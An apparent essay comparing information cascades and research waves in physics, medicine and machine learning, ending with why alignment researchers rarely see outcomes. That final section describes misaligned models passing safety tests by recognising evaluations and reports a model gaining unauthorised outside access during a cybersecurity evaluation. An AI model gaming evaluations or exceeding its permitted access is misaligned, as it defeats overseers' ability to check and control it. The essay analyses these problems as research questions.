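All of these models assume that people draw the right conclusions from what they see. In *Information Cascades with Informative Ratings*, Conlon, Healy and Yoon (2016) tested what happens when real people can see the results of earlier choices. Undergraduates at Ohio State University took turns deciding whether to buy a product, represented by a jar of coloured balls that was equally likely to be good or bad. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the jar, and its colour correctly indicated the jar's quality 5/9 of the time. Buying earned 20 points if the jar was good and lost 20 if it was bad, while passing earned nothing.

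Each buyer also drew a random bonus or penalty of up to 30 points, so a good product could give a bad experience. In six of the ten sessions, participants could see ratings showing whether earlier buyers had gained points overall. These ratings matched the true quality 4/7 of the time, making them slightly more reliable than a private signal. The other four sessions had no ratings. Participants played in groups of eight or nine for ten or twenty rounds.

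In the experiment, people who passed on the product left no rating, so ratings could correct a crowd that was wrongly buying but not one that was wrongly passing. A product wrongly passed over corresponds to a neglected research approach. The researchers expected ratings to reduce wrong cascades when the product was bad and to increase them when it was good, because a few unlucky ratings could put everyone off a good product, after which no new ratings would appear.

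| Measure | Without ratings | With ratings | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a buying cascade | 3.22 decisions | 2.24 decisions | below 0.001 |
| Average length of a passing cascade | 2.26 decisions | 1.71 decisions | 0.092 |
| Average run of consecutive purchases | 2.93 decisions | 2.71 decisions | 0.332 |
| Average run of consecutive passes | 1.69 decisions | 1.64 decisions | 0.861 |
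| Buying cascades per round | 0.82 | 1.03 | not given |
| Passing cascades per round | 0.22 | 0.40 | not given |

Buying cascades became clearly shorter, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Conlon and colleagues could not observe what participants believed, so they identified cascades by calculating what a perfectly rational person would have believed. Under this definition, a bad rating can end a cascade even if everyone keeps buying. Runs of purchases, which depend only on what participants did, hardly changed.

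Ratings also did not clearly make the crowd more accurate. When the product was bad, the share of cascades that were wrong fell, as predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.200). When the product was good, there was no sign of the predicted harm (p = 0.671). Even ideal participants would have gained little from ratings this weak. In the model, the first rating after a buying cascade starts would make private signals matter again 57% of the time if the cascade is wrong and 43% of the time if it is right.

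The largest effect, which nobody had predicted, was that participants bought far too often. When the product was bad, more than half of all cascades were wrong, with or without ratings. Conlon and colleagues estimate that participants behaved as if they were 8 percentage points more confident in the product than the evidence justified, or 5 points when they could see ratings. They suggest that people may enjoy a small gamble or find it dull to pass.

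This habit often protected participants from the trap in Cao and Hirshleifer's model, where once a group with ratings starts passing, everyone passes until the end of the round. In the experiment, fewer than 40% of passing cascades lasted that long, because somebody usually bought anyway. Researchers may also like trying things, but a taste for small gambles is a weak reason to expect someone to spend years on an unpopular approach.

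Participants in another experiment broke out of cascades without seeing any outcomes. In *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2007), students at Caltech and UCLA guessed in turn which of two urns the experimenters had chosen. Each student saw all earlier guesses and drew one ball as a private signal, which was right either 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. They learned the answer only after everyone had guessed. The sequences had 20 or 40 people, compared with about six in earlier experiments.

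A cascade formed in every sequence, but few lasted to the end, and most sequences went through several in succession. In theory, practically every sequence should have produced a cascade that lasted to the end. The working-paper version by Goeree and colleagues reports that the first cascade survived to the end in 17 of 206 sequences of 20 guesses and 8 of 116 sequences of 40. *Learning and Status in Social Networks* (Rogers, 2006), a thesis by one of the paper's co-authors, repeats the count for the 40-guess sequences.

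Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had a private signal against it, so the breaks carried information. The next cascade was on the right urn about 21% of the time after a wrong cascade broke, and on the wrong urn less than 6% of the time after a right one broke. Cascades therefore tended to improve, but slowly, because most broken wrong cascades formed again on the same urn.

Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when the expected loss is larger. People whose private information contradicts the crowd expect to lose less by dissenting than others do, so observers can treat dissent as evidence of such information. Following the crowd also provides a little evidence, because someone with contrary information might have dissented. The model predicts that a group of unlimited size eventually learns the truth. The published paper also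 finds that participants gave their private information more weight than they should have, which makes dissent more common.

The same reasoning implies that a long-lived cascade is harder to break than a new one. Public belief stays fixed during a cascade in the basic model, but in this one it keeps rising as people conform, so each further person is less likely to dissent. Rogers reports that cascades in the laboratory followed this pattern. They also lasted longer when private signals were more accurate. In sequences of 40 guesses, the average cascade lasted 2.0 guesses when signals were right 5/9 of the time and 7.8 when they were right 6/9 of the time.

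If researchers are like these students, some will trust their own judgement more than the basic model allows, and a field could begin to correct itself before any outcomes arrive. But the students risked very little by dissenting, because a wrong guess cost them 90 cents and another round began a few minutes later. A researcher who leaves a popular approach may lose several years and a job, and according to Goeree and colleagues, people deviate less when they have more to lose by it. Dissent is therefore likely to be much rarer in research, although one dissenter can also reveal more. A researcher who tries a neglected approach produces results that the field would otherwise never have seen, while a student who broke a cascade revealed at most one weak private signal.

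## Research waves in fields with fast and slow feedback

The students in these experiments learned the right answer within minutes, while researchers wait weeks or decades. If slow feedback prolongs a mistaken convergence, waves of work on a wrong idea should end sooner in fields where decisive results come sooner. A wave here means a surge of people who work on one topic or adopt one treatment, for whatever reason, so it need not be a cascade. The table compares five waves, although researchers still dispute whether the last one is a mistake.

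| Wave | What set it off | How many followed | Decisive result | Wait for that result | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 GeV diphoton signal | Surplus photon pairs in two experiments, December 2015 | 400 to 500 theory papers | No surplus in the larger 2016 data set | Under 8 months | Almost at once |
| LK-99 superconductor | A Korean team's preprints, July 2023 | Research teams in several countries | An impurity explained the drop in resistance | About a month | Mostly within weeks |
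| Transformer modifications | The success of the Transformer design, from 2017 | More than 40 modifications in one retest, 19 newer ones in another | None for the whole group; the two retests found that few helped | About 3 years to the first broad retest | Most users had never adopted them; new proposals continue |
| Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer | Encouraging early-stage trials | 20,000 to more than 41,000 patients | Randomized trials, April 1999 | About a decade | Within a few years |
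| Amyloid account of Alzheimer's disease | Amyloid deposits in patients' brains | More than 20,000 people in antibody trials alone | None that both sides accept | Over 30 years so far | None; two antibodies are on sale |

### The 750 GeV signal

On 15 December 2015 ATLAS and CMS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at a combined mass of about 750 GeV, six times the mass of the Higgs boson. A new particle that decays into two photons would produce a bump like this in the data. *What Makes A Discovery* (2023) gives the bump's initial strength as 3.9 standard deviations at ATLAS and 3.4 at CMS, which correspond to probabilities of 0.005% and 0.03% that it would arise by chance. Those figures apply to a bump at one particular mass. Allowing for the other masses where a bump could have appeared lowers the strength to 2.1 and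 1.6 standard deviations, or chances of roughly 2% and 5%.

Theorists wrote hundreds of papers to explain the bump. CERN's *ICHEP 2016* (2016) reports more than 400, and Commissariat's *And so to bed for the 750 GeV bump* (2016) reports about 500. *Particle physics facing a pandemic* (2021) attributes a small peak in the field's yearly count of papers to this wave.

Physicists call this behaviour ambulance chasing. Backović (2016) modelled it in *A Theory of Ambulance Chasing* while the wave was still going on. In the model, the number of new papers each day is random, and its average falls as interest fades and untried ideas run out. If the average t days after the announcement is proportional to 1/t, the total grows logarithmically, so about as many papers appear between days 100 and 200 as between days 50 and 100. If the average falls exponentially, the total levels off. Each version has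 two adjustable parameters, and each fitted nine waves that began between 2007 and 2015.

Backović's 1/t version predicted, from the first 50 days of data on the diphoton signal, 304 papers by 1 September 2016, give or take 34. That looks too low, though the comparison with later totals is loose because those totals are round numbers and Backović counted papers that cited the original result. One possible reason for the shortfall is that papers prompt other papers, an effect Backović acknowledged but expected to matter only briefly.

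On 5 August 2016, less than eight months after the announcement, ATLAS and CMS reported at a conference in Chicago that the much larger 2016 data set contained no significant surplus near 750 GeV. Physics Today's *Prospective particle disappears in new LHC data* (2016) called the particle "all but ruled out". The physicist Adam Falkowski wrote on the blog Resonaances (2016) that the bump was most likely a random fluctuation. He added that the experimenters had been playing it down in their official statements, but that the theorists had some explaining to do.

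The theorists probably had not been in a cascade, though. *What Makes A Discovery* reports that even the most enthusiastic of them put the chance of new physics at about 50%. At those odds it was reasonable to write a paper quickly, since an early explanation of a real particle would be cited many times, and Backović names citation counts as part of the motive. This was closer to a herd held together by rewards, and the new data still ended it because they also removed the reward.

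Another signal from the same collider lasted longer. In 2016 CMS had a diphoton surplus of 2.9 standard deviations at about 95 GeV. The statistical significance of a real signal grows with the square root of the amount of data, and ATLAS and CMS together later had about eight times as much. *The infamous 95 GeV b b̄ excess at LEP* (2024) points out that a real particle should therefore have reached about 8.2 standard deviations, but the surplus was still only about 3. It had not vanished, however, and its supporters went on defending it in papers by citing a small surplus at 98 GeV from LEP, CERN's previous collider. They argued that LEP measured masses so imprecisely that 98 could really be 95. The 2024 paper disputes this by showing that LEP's precision was not that different from the LHC's.

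### LK-99

In July 2023 a Korean team announced that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducts electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. All established superconductors need deep cooling at ordinary pressure. The team reported that resistance dropped sharply at about 378 kelvin (105 °C). A sample that levitated above a magnet caused what *On the Experimental Evidence for Possible Superconductivity in LK99* (2023) calls an "outburst of worldwide exuberance".

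The first replications gave conflicting results. One group reported superconductivity, but only below 110 kelvin, and another reported levitation and a transition near 325 kelvin. The same August paper found no superconductivity in its own samples. *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023), from the same month, attributes the disagreement to uneven samples and the lack of a precise recipe, and adds that no experiment had reproduced the original claim. The early feedback was fast but noisy, and counting successes and failures alone could have taken some time to settle the question.

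A specific explanation that other laboratories could check settled the question. Samples of LK-99 usually contain copper sulfide, which changes its crystal structure at about 104 °C, almost exactly where the Korean team had seen resistance drop. Researchers measured pure copper sulfide and found that its resistance falls by three to four orders of magnitude at the transition but does not reach zero. By September, *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution* (2023) had reported dissolving out the copper sulfide and concluded that the remaining material was a semiconductor.

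The most complete test came in November, when *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023) followed the published recipe closely and reproduced the anomalies. A sample without copper sulfide had none of them and barely conducted, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres. Pure copper sulfide had similar anomalies. These results are much stronger evidence against superconductivity than another failed replication, because critics can always blame a failure on a badly made sample.

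LK-99 is a poor example of a wrong cascade because most of the teams that joined the wave did so to test the claim, and their work both made the topic popular and refuted it. Theorists who wrote about the 750 GeV signal, by contrast, could not affect the result however many papers they wrote.

### Transformer modifications

The Transformer is the neural-network design behind most current language models. Researchers have proposed many changes to it and can test each one in days, using measures the field trusts. If fast testing were enough, changes that don't work should drop out of the literature quickly.

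In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) retested more than 40 published Transformer modifications in one shared codebase, on a model of about 220 million parameters, and found that many brought no improvement. They suggest that some modifications may help only in the setting where their inventors tried them, or may rely on details of one implementation. The inventors had feedback on their modifications, but it came from their own setups.

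In a more recent retest, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result with newer proposals and larger models. The team trained 19 modified models and an unmodified baseline, each with 1.2 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same training settings, then averaged each model's accuracy over 12 standard tests. They trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to measure how much scores vary by chance. The standard deviation was 0.2 percentage points, and they treated a difference of more than twice that as notable.

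| Result at 1.2 billion parameters | Number of modifications |
|---|---|
| Notably better than the baseline | 6 |
| No clear difference | 7 |
| Notably worse than the baseline | 6 |
| Better after correction for 19 comparisons | 2 |
| Better after correction, and trained stably at 3 billion parameters | 1 |

The six better modifications gained between 0.4 and 0.9 points. An inventor who runs the baseline once and tries several versions of a new design can easily find gains of that size by chance. Even the last row relies on only three baseline runs to estimate how much scores vary by chance, although the surviving modification, Softpick, also beat the baseline when Zhao and colleagues trained it three times. HybridNorm, the modification that dropped out at the larger size, failed in the same way in all three attempts.

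Validation loss, one of the field's trusted measures, can be misleading. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. One modification had a loss only 2.4% worse than the baseline, but its average accuracy was 16 points lower. Anyone who looked at loss alone would have thought the modification nearly harmless.

Zhao and colleagues may underrate some of the designs. They did not tune the training settings for each one, and they chose the modifications themselves, so "most do not transfer" applies to their selection. Some designs are meant for long documents, but the models tested process only 1,024 tokens (word fragments) at a time.

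Narang and colleagues observed that the most widely used Transformer models contained few of the modifications and stayed close to the original design. The developers of those models had good reason to check whether a change helped, and apparently most did not adopt changes that failed to help them. Quick feedback therefore worked fairly well to keep unhelpful changes out of widely used models, but it did much less for the literature, where an author can publish a gain and move on before anyone else repeats the test. A training run at the smaller size took Zhao and colleagues about 16 hours on eight accelerator chips, yet their retest came five years after the one that inspired it. Someone has to want a shared comparison enough to fund it, and inventors gain little from one.

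### Bone marrow transplants for breast cancer

High-dose chemotherapy kills cancer cells but also destroys bone marrow, which makes blood, so doctors can remove some of the patient's marrow first and return it afterwards. Testing Treatments, a guide to fair tests of medical claims, explains that a version of this procedure had long worked against blood cancers because the cancer was in the marrow that doctors replaced. The reasoning for using it against breast cancer was different and untested.

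Doctors first tried high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant on women with breast cancer in the late 1970s, and it spread widely from the late 1980s. According to CGTLive, encouraging early-stage trials led enthusiasts to promote it as a great leap forward, and breast cancer became the leading reason for such transplants in North America, most of which took place outside any trial. Insurers resisted, but most health plans reluctantly agreed to pay, according to Mello and Brennan (2001) in *The controversy over high-dose chemotherapy with autologous bone marrow transplant*. They count more than 41,000 patients in the 1990s. Other estimates are lower, at about 30,000 women in a CancerNetwork interview and more than 20,000 Americans in a patient advocate's essay, *When Clinical Trials Are Compromised*.

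Doctors did see outcomes during this time, but these could mislead them. CancerNetwork's *Survey Builds Case for Transplants in Breast Ca* describes a survey of 42 American transplant centres by William Peters, who compared 2,601 recipients with published data on similar women who had conventional treatment and saw an advantage for the transplants. But doctors don't choose transplant patients at random, and a woman fit enough to survive the procedure may well have lived longer on ordinary chemotherapy too. Thousands of such cases can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

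Randomized trials avoid this problem because chance decides who gets which treatment. But women who could get a transplant outside a trial had little reason to join one and accept a 50% chance of not getting it. Testing Treatments reports that enrolment took seven years instead of the expected three. By Mello and Brennan's count, the decade averaged about 4,100 transplants a year, so the four extra years correspond to roughly 16,000 more patients. In the waiting-time formula, a larger field corrects itself sooner if each newcomer adds independent evidence, but here each patient who got a transplant outside the trials delayed the trial results.

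Results from the first group of trials came out in April 1999 and were mixed. California Healthline's *BREAST CANCER* collected reactions. Allen Lichter, president of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, called one positive study encouraging but inferred from the negative ones that any real difference had to be modest: "This is not like penicillin and pneumonia, where you can't miss it." Fran Visco of the National Breast Cancer Coalition said the trials showed no benefit and advised women against the treatment.

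The 1999 results were mixed, but they were enough that transplants had fallen into disuse by 2003, the Los Angeles Times' *Breast Cancer Treatment Faulted* reported. Two more trials that year found a longer time to relapse in selected women but no overall gain in survival, and a systematic review in 2004 again found no convincing benefit. The cancer charity Susan G. Komen puts deaths from the treatment at about 6% of patients. If that rate applied to all 41,000, the procedure killed nearly 2,500 people.

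A modest benefit would have been a weak reason to keep using such a dangerous treatment, which may be why doctors gave it up on imperfect evidence. Nearly all of the delay in abandoning it came before the trial results were published. Use then declined within a few years, despite a decade of momentum and the support of paying hospitals and hopeful patients.

### The amyloid account of Alzheimer's disease

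In Alzheimer's disease, the protein amyloid beta forms clumps called plaques in the brain. The amyloid cascade hypothesis holds that this build-up starts the disease. It has been the leading theory in drug development for about thirty years, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer's Disease*. It is hard to test partly because amyloid may begin to aggregate up to 25 years before the first symptoms, according to *Beyond the Cochrane review*.

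Drug trials give the most direct evidence. *Beyond the Cochrane review*, which defends the treatments, acknowledges that before 2022 every potential drug aimed at amyloid had failed to show a significant clinical benefit. *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules* describes a 2021 analysis of 18 late-stage trials with 21,122 participants, in which antibodies removed a great deal of amyloid but had little effect on most clinical measures. These results had at least three possible explanations. Plaques might not drive the disease once it is established, patients might get the drugs too late, or the antibodies might attack the wrong form of amyloid or attack it in the wrong way.

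Only the first explanation counts against the hypothesis, so each failure was weak evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a trial fails 80% of the time if the hypothesis is right, because of bad timing or a poor drug, and 97.5% of the time if it is wrong. One failure then multiplies the odds against the hypothesis by about 1.22, roughly the same as an outcome with r = 0.55 in the waiting-time formula. Ten independent failures multiply them by about 7. A single success would multiply the odds in favour by 8, outweighing all ten failures. If the failures share a cause, such as treating everyone too late, they are even weaker evidence.

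Two antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, then succeeded in late-stage trials, which found statistically significant slowing of decline in people with early Alzheimer's disease. The US Food and Drug Administration gave lecanemab full approval in July 2023 and approved donanemab in July 2024. An earlier antibody, aducanumab, received accelerated approval in 2021, but its maker, Biogen, discontinued it in 2024. Hardy (2025), in *Alzheimer's Disease*, regards lecanemab and donanemab as a turning point for understanding the disease, but calls current therapies imperfect. John Hardy helped formulate the amyloid hypothesis, so he is hardly a neutral judge, but the regulatory approvals are independent of his view.

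In April 2026 Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, reached a much less favourable verdict. Its review, *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, covered 17 trials of seven antibodies, with 20,342 participants. Cochrane judged that after 18 months the drugs had a trivial effect on thinking and dementia severity, and at best a small effect on daily functioning. Brain swelling appeared in 119 of every 1,000 people on the drugs and 12 of every 1,000 on placebo. The reviewers recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

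Critics objected to the pooling. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that 15 of the 17 trials involved failed or withdrawn drugs, so the averages are weak evidence about the two antibodies doctors now prescribe. The Alzheimer's Association told HealthDay that the analysis had inappropriately included less relevant studies, and that patients in ordinary clinics were doing about as well as those in the approval trials. The two sides have partly been answering different questions, since pooling is a reasonable way to test whether removing amyloid helps in general but a poor way to test whether lecanemab does.

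A September 2026 appraisal, *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease*, describes the review as careful and correctly carried out, but disputes one inference and calls the advice to look beyond amyloid the most contested part. A small benefit at 18 months in people who already have symptoms does not show what starts the disease decades earlier.

More recent results have not ended the dispute. In November 2026 the makers of lecanemab reported that five years of continuous treatment lowered the risk of progressing to the next stage of the disease by 36% (pharmaphorum, *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD*, 2026). However, they compared treated patients with untreated people in separate studies, as the randomized comparison with placebo had ended at 18 months (EconoTimes, *Eisai and Biogen Report Five-Year Leqembi Results Against External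 Cohorts*, 2026). People who stay on a drug for five years may differ from those in the outside studies, and Peters's transplant survey had the same weakness. Unlike the transplants, lecanemab had a positive randomized trial first, so the five-year figures extend a known effect.

*A Donanemab (LY3002813) Study in Participants With Preclinical Alzheimer's Disease (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3)*, run by the drug's maker, Eli Lilly, enrolled about 3,000 people who have no symptoms yet. The trial began in August 2021 and should reach its main result in November 2027. A clear benefit would strongly support the amyloid account. A failure would make it harder to blame late treatment, although defenders could still argue that even these people needed the drug sooner.

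Rival approaches are also producing results. At the November meeting, Biogen reported that diranersen, a drug that targets a different protein called tau, had slowed decline by 38% over 96 weeks at one dose level in a mid-stage trial. Higher doses had worked less well in an earlier report, which is a reason for caution. A larger trial should start in 2027. In Cao and Hirshleifer's model, a neglected rival stays neglected because nobody tries it. Alzheimer's researchers have at least begun to try some rivals to amyloid, whether or not amyloid proves to be the right target.

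### How far the comparison goes

Five cases chosen with hindsight cannot establish how much slow feedback prolongs a wave. The 750 GeV signal and LK-99 are well known partly because they collapsed so quickly, so choosing famous cases like these makes fast fields look good. The list also leaves out crowds that were right, such as the doctors who took up marrow transplants for blood cancer, because those crowds are not studied as failures.

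How long a wave lasts is also an imperfect measure of correction, because people can simply lose interest. One of Backović's nine waves concerned "unparticles", a speculative kind of matter proposed in 2007. The number of papers followed the exponential version of the model almost exactly, so enthusiasm was high at first and then died away. In a field with little evidence, an idea could go out of fashion in the same way whether it was right or wrong.

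The fast and slow cases differ in more than speed. A theorist could write about the diphoton signal at little expense, and a laboratory could make LK-99 from a published recipe. A transplant trial needed hundreds of seriously ill volunteers. The companies that made the antibodies have a large stake in the answer, and they paid for all 17 trials in the Cochrane review. Patients with a fatal disease also have good reasons to want a treatment before the evidence is in. Any of these differences could lengthen a wave by itself.

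Comparisons within one field are more informative because they hold more of this constant. Doctors, insurers and patients had much the same incentives in 1998 as in 2000, and the main change in between was that randomized trials reported. The decline that followed is the best evidence among the five cases that a wave had lasted because outcomes came late. In particle physics, Backović's data include the diphoton signal and two other claims. Physicists traced a 2011 report of neutrinos travelling faster than light to an experimental error after about 190 days, and an analysis of cosmic dust undercut a 2014 claim to have detected a signal from the early universe after about 320 days. The 95 GeV signal, in the same field and with some of the same machines, outlived all three because its supporters did not accept that the larger data set had settled the question.

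Someone must also be willing to run the decisive test. The LHC was going to collect more data in 2016 regardless of what theorists wrote, and Backović could name the summer conferences where the answer would probably be announced. The transplant trials, by contrast, depended on volunteers, and the treatment's popularity left them short. The test for Transformer modifications required few resources and was available all along, but most authors left it to others.

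## Why alignment researchers rarely see whether an approach works

The trials that ended the transplant wave were slow to enrol patients, but doctors knew what a decisive trial would look like. Nobody can yet run an equivalent test in alignment at any price. Several obstacles keep researchers from directly observing whether an approach works.

### What stands in the way of an outcome

The systems that matter most do not exist yet, so researchers test their methods on current models. Bowkis and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that people could reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than humans. Misalignment in such models is often easy to catch, because the reasoning they write before acting tends to reveal their intentions, or they do something obviously deceptive. A method that relies on either sign could fail on a system that doesn't show it.

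When a stronger system arrives, the most informative test will be too dangerous to run, because it would give the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. Scientists in other fields have also held false beliefs for long periods. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists abandoned it after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905, and believing in it for a few decades did little damage. A similar mistake in alignment could lead a company to deploy a misaligned system before anyone found the error.

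A failed approach can also produce the same test result as a successful one, because a misaligned model may pass by recognising that it is being tested. Suppose an aligned model passes 99% of the time and a misaligned model that is bad at recognising tests passes 50% of the time. A pass then roughly doubles the odds that the model is aligned. If the misaligned model is good at recognising tests and passes 95% of the time, a pass multiplies those odds by only 1.04, about as much as one outcome with r = 0.51 in the waiting-time formula. A failed test would still be strong evidence of misalignment, at 5 to 1, but the misaligned model would fail only one test in twenty.

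AI companies acknowledge this problem. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, partly because of its experience with earlier models. The report's stated limitations include the possibilities that models recognise evaluations more often than the company believes, and that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow.

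Researchers can take months to notice a failure even when it has been logged and no model is hiding anything. In January 2026 an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity evaluation. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three other incidents but missed this one. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August, about seven months after the incident, while assembling material for the outside evaluator METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million, and found nothing else as serious.

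### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Another obstacle is that much alignment research has no agreed way to check its results. Bowkis and colleagues borrow a distinction from Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify the criteria. Bowkis and colleagues call the difficult ones, where human judgement is systematically flawed, hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks.

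One such task is deciding what an experiment on today's models implies about a much stronger system. Another is steering a body of research, which includes judging whether a direction is worth pursuing, as every researcher in the cascade model has to do. Bowkis and colleagues are mainly concerned with plans to hand alignment research over to AI agents, but they say these errors occur whether people or agents do the work.

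Researchers who make models more capable can see much more easily whether an approach works. They train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) ranks research by how easily people can evaluate it and finds alignment work at every level. The table uses Carlsmith's kinds of research and adds a last column on what each leaves open about the ground truth.

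| Kind of research | Example in alignment | How people evaluate it | What they may still not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | Reducing how often a model cheats on its tasks | Check whether the rate fell | Whether a stronger model would stop cheating or hide it better |
| Normal science | Experiments on what leads a model to pursue hidden goals | Repeat the experiment and test the explanation's predictions | Whether the explanation holds for systems nobody has built |
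| Conceptual research | Working out how a future system might go wrong | Think and argue about it | Whether the argument is right |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about evaluating alignment research that resembles physics and biology, as much of it seems to. People have a good record of evaluating work in those fields, thanks to experiments and formal methods such as mathematics. Their record is weaker for conceptual research, which Carlsmith compares to philosophy and futurism, where disagreements persist because nobody ever sees the answer.

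This optimism is reasonable when the question is whether a finding is correct. But a team can show conclusively that a technique reduces cheating in this year's models and still have little idea whether it will help with much stronger ones. A field can therefore produce sound, repeatable results quickly while having little evidence about which approaches will work on those stronger models.

Research can also become easier to evaluate over time. Carlsmith counts the early proposals for debate as conceptual work, and notes that some such ideas became testable as models improved. In the waiting-time formula, this is a lag that ends without extra effort by researchers. However, the ideas can still only be tested on the models available at the time.

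Researchers disagree about how much conceptual alignment research matters. In Carlsmith's experience, some think it is basically the only kind that counts, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Carlsmith expects that people could use mainly empirical work to build an AI as good at alignment research as the best humans, but assumes that making superintelligence safe will also take conceptual advances.

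### Reception in place of results

Without outcomes, researchers need another way to judge their progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says that by default a project gets "one bit of supervision", which is how well people receive the paper. He imagines an alignment researcher trying to explain the job to an outsider, who suggests fixing models that cheat on coding tasks or flatter their users. The researcher replies that these problems are more like test cases for a general solution, and that fixing only one of them might or might not be real progress.

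Marks argues that this vagueness causes several problems. Newcomers don't know what to work on, and people argue about which approaches are working because they can't measure it. The field also defers to a small group of thought leaders, who disagree with one another and may be wrong. Marks contrasts this with areas such as model architecture design, where researchers agree on a number to improve. The contrast is slightly overstated, since many published Transformer modifications failed to help when other people retested them.

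The cascade model suggests another reason to distrust a paper's reception as evidence that its approach works. During a cascade on approach A, reviewers think A is the better approach whether their private signals favour it or not. If they praise work on whichever approach they think is better, their praise provides no new evidence about A. They may still catch a badly run experiment, but a warm reception for the hundredth paper on A should not raise anyone's confidence that A will work. Deference makes this worse, because a hundred reviewers who follow the same three people provide at most three independent opinions.

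Richard Ngo strongly disagreed in a comment on Marks's essay, arguing that research projects get a huge amount of feedback from reality and that scientists should build theories that predict reality well, whatever other people think of those theories. Ngo held that great researchers can judge the quality of their own work. Ngo thought it appropriate for junior researchers to be unsure what to work on in such a confusing field, and was happy for them to disagree and pursue different bets. Ngo also argued that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people astray, and that the bigger a scientific advance is, the harder it is to say beforehand which problems it should solve. For example, few people could have listed the puzzles that Darwin's theory would resolve before he developed it.

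Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that the essay proposed one specific measure, the success rate of AI agents that search models for hidden flaws. Marks added that Ngo's points might describe a healthy young field, but did not show that learning which approaches are working would be harmful. Marks also suggested that researchers can prove an insight is real by solving a problem nobody else can solve, as atomic physicists did in 1945.

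Ngo is right that an experiment can show a researcher is wrong, regardless of what others in the field think. But the experiment tests the model in the laboratory, and Marks's complaint is mostly about judging whether a whole line of work is succeeding. Researchers get much less evidence on that question.

Ngo's advice to junior researchers has another advantage. A split among people who choose independently is much stronger evidence than a unanimous cascade, so researchers in a field that encourages disagreement could learn something even without seeing outcomes. But somebody has to employ the dissenters, and reputational herding gives them a reason to keep quiet.

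### Why tractable problems may draw a crowd

In December 2024 the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth compared most alignment researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. He argued that, without outcomes to judge their work by, they work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not those problems decide if humanity survives.

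Wentworth argued that much of this is simple selection. He imagined two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even if someone has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, produces some modest results and feels that he is making progress, so he stays. Everyone can see that he has produced something, so funders keep paying him, although nobody can easily measure whether his work helps with alignment.

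Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose newcomers divide evenly between a tractable problem and a hard one. Each year, 80% of those on the tractable problem and 10% of those on the hard one get results. 90% of the people with results stay for another year, as do 40% of those without. After three years, 51% of the first group and 9% of the second remain, so about 85% of the remaining researchers work on the tractable problem.

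In this example, researchers don't imitate each other or learn which problem matters more. This crowding differs from a cascade or a herd sustained by rewards, although funding can strengthen it. It also makes researchers' independent choices weaker evidence of which problem matters more. An observer who sees 85% of experienced researchers working on one problem might take that as a strong collective judgement, when it only reflects which researchers had results to show.

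Wentworth also gave psychological and institutional causes. People who glimpse the hard part of a problem see no way to start, so they turn to something easier and justify the choice afterwards. AI companies that want to move fast tend to adopt the theory of risk most compatible with doing so. The field also recruited too many ordinary science undergraduates through university clubs, while the hard problems require something like the skill of a physicist with a doctorate. Wentworth allowed that the tractable problems might be the right ones under the selection argument, but assumed that they mostly aren't.

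Many alignment researchers disputed this. One of the best replies compared alignment with research on AI capabilities. Sceptics long dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence. At least 90% of the papers at a leading conference contributed nothing towards general AI, and some of the most important papers drew little attention when they appeared, yet the field progressed extremely fast. Work that helps solve a hard problem doesn't always seem to address the hardest part of it.

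Wentworth answered that the trouble was that poor alignment research attracted the most followers, not that there was so much of it. A better criterion was whether a piece of work would still be useful once people had solved the rest of the problem. Both sides agreed that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside models, might meet this criterion, though Wentworth thought it would take about ten times as long as the field seemed to have.

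In capabilities research, neglected ideas such as training ever larger models eventually caught on because anyone could see that the larger models worked. Alignment has no equally visible success to draw attention to a neglected good idea, so a large share of poor work could do more lasting damage than in capabilities research.

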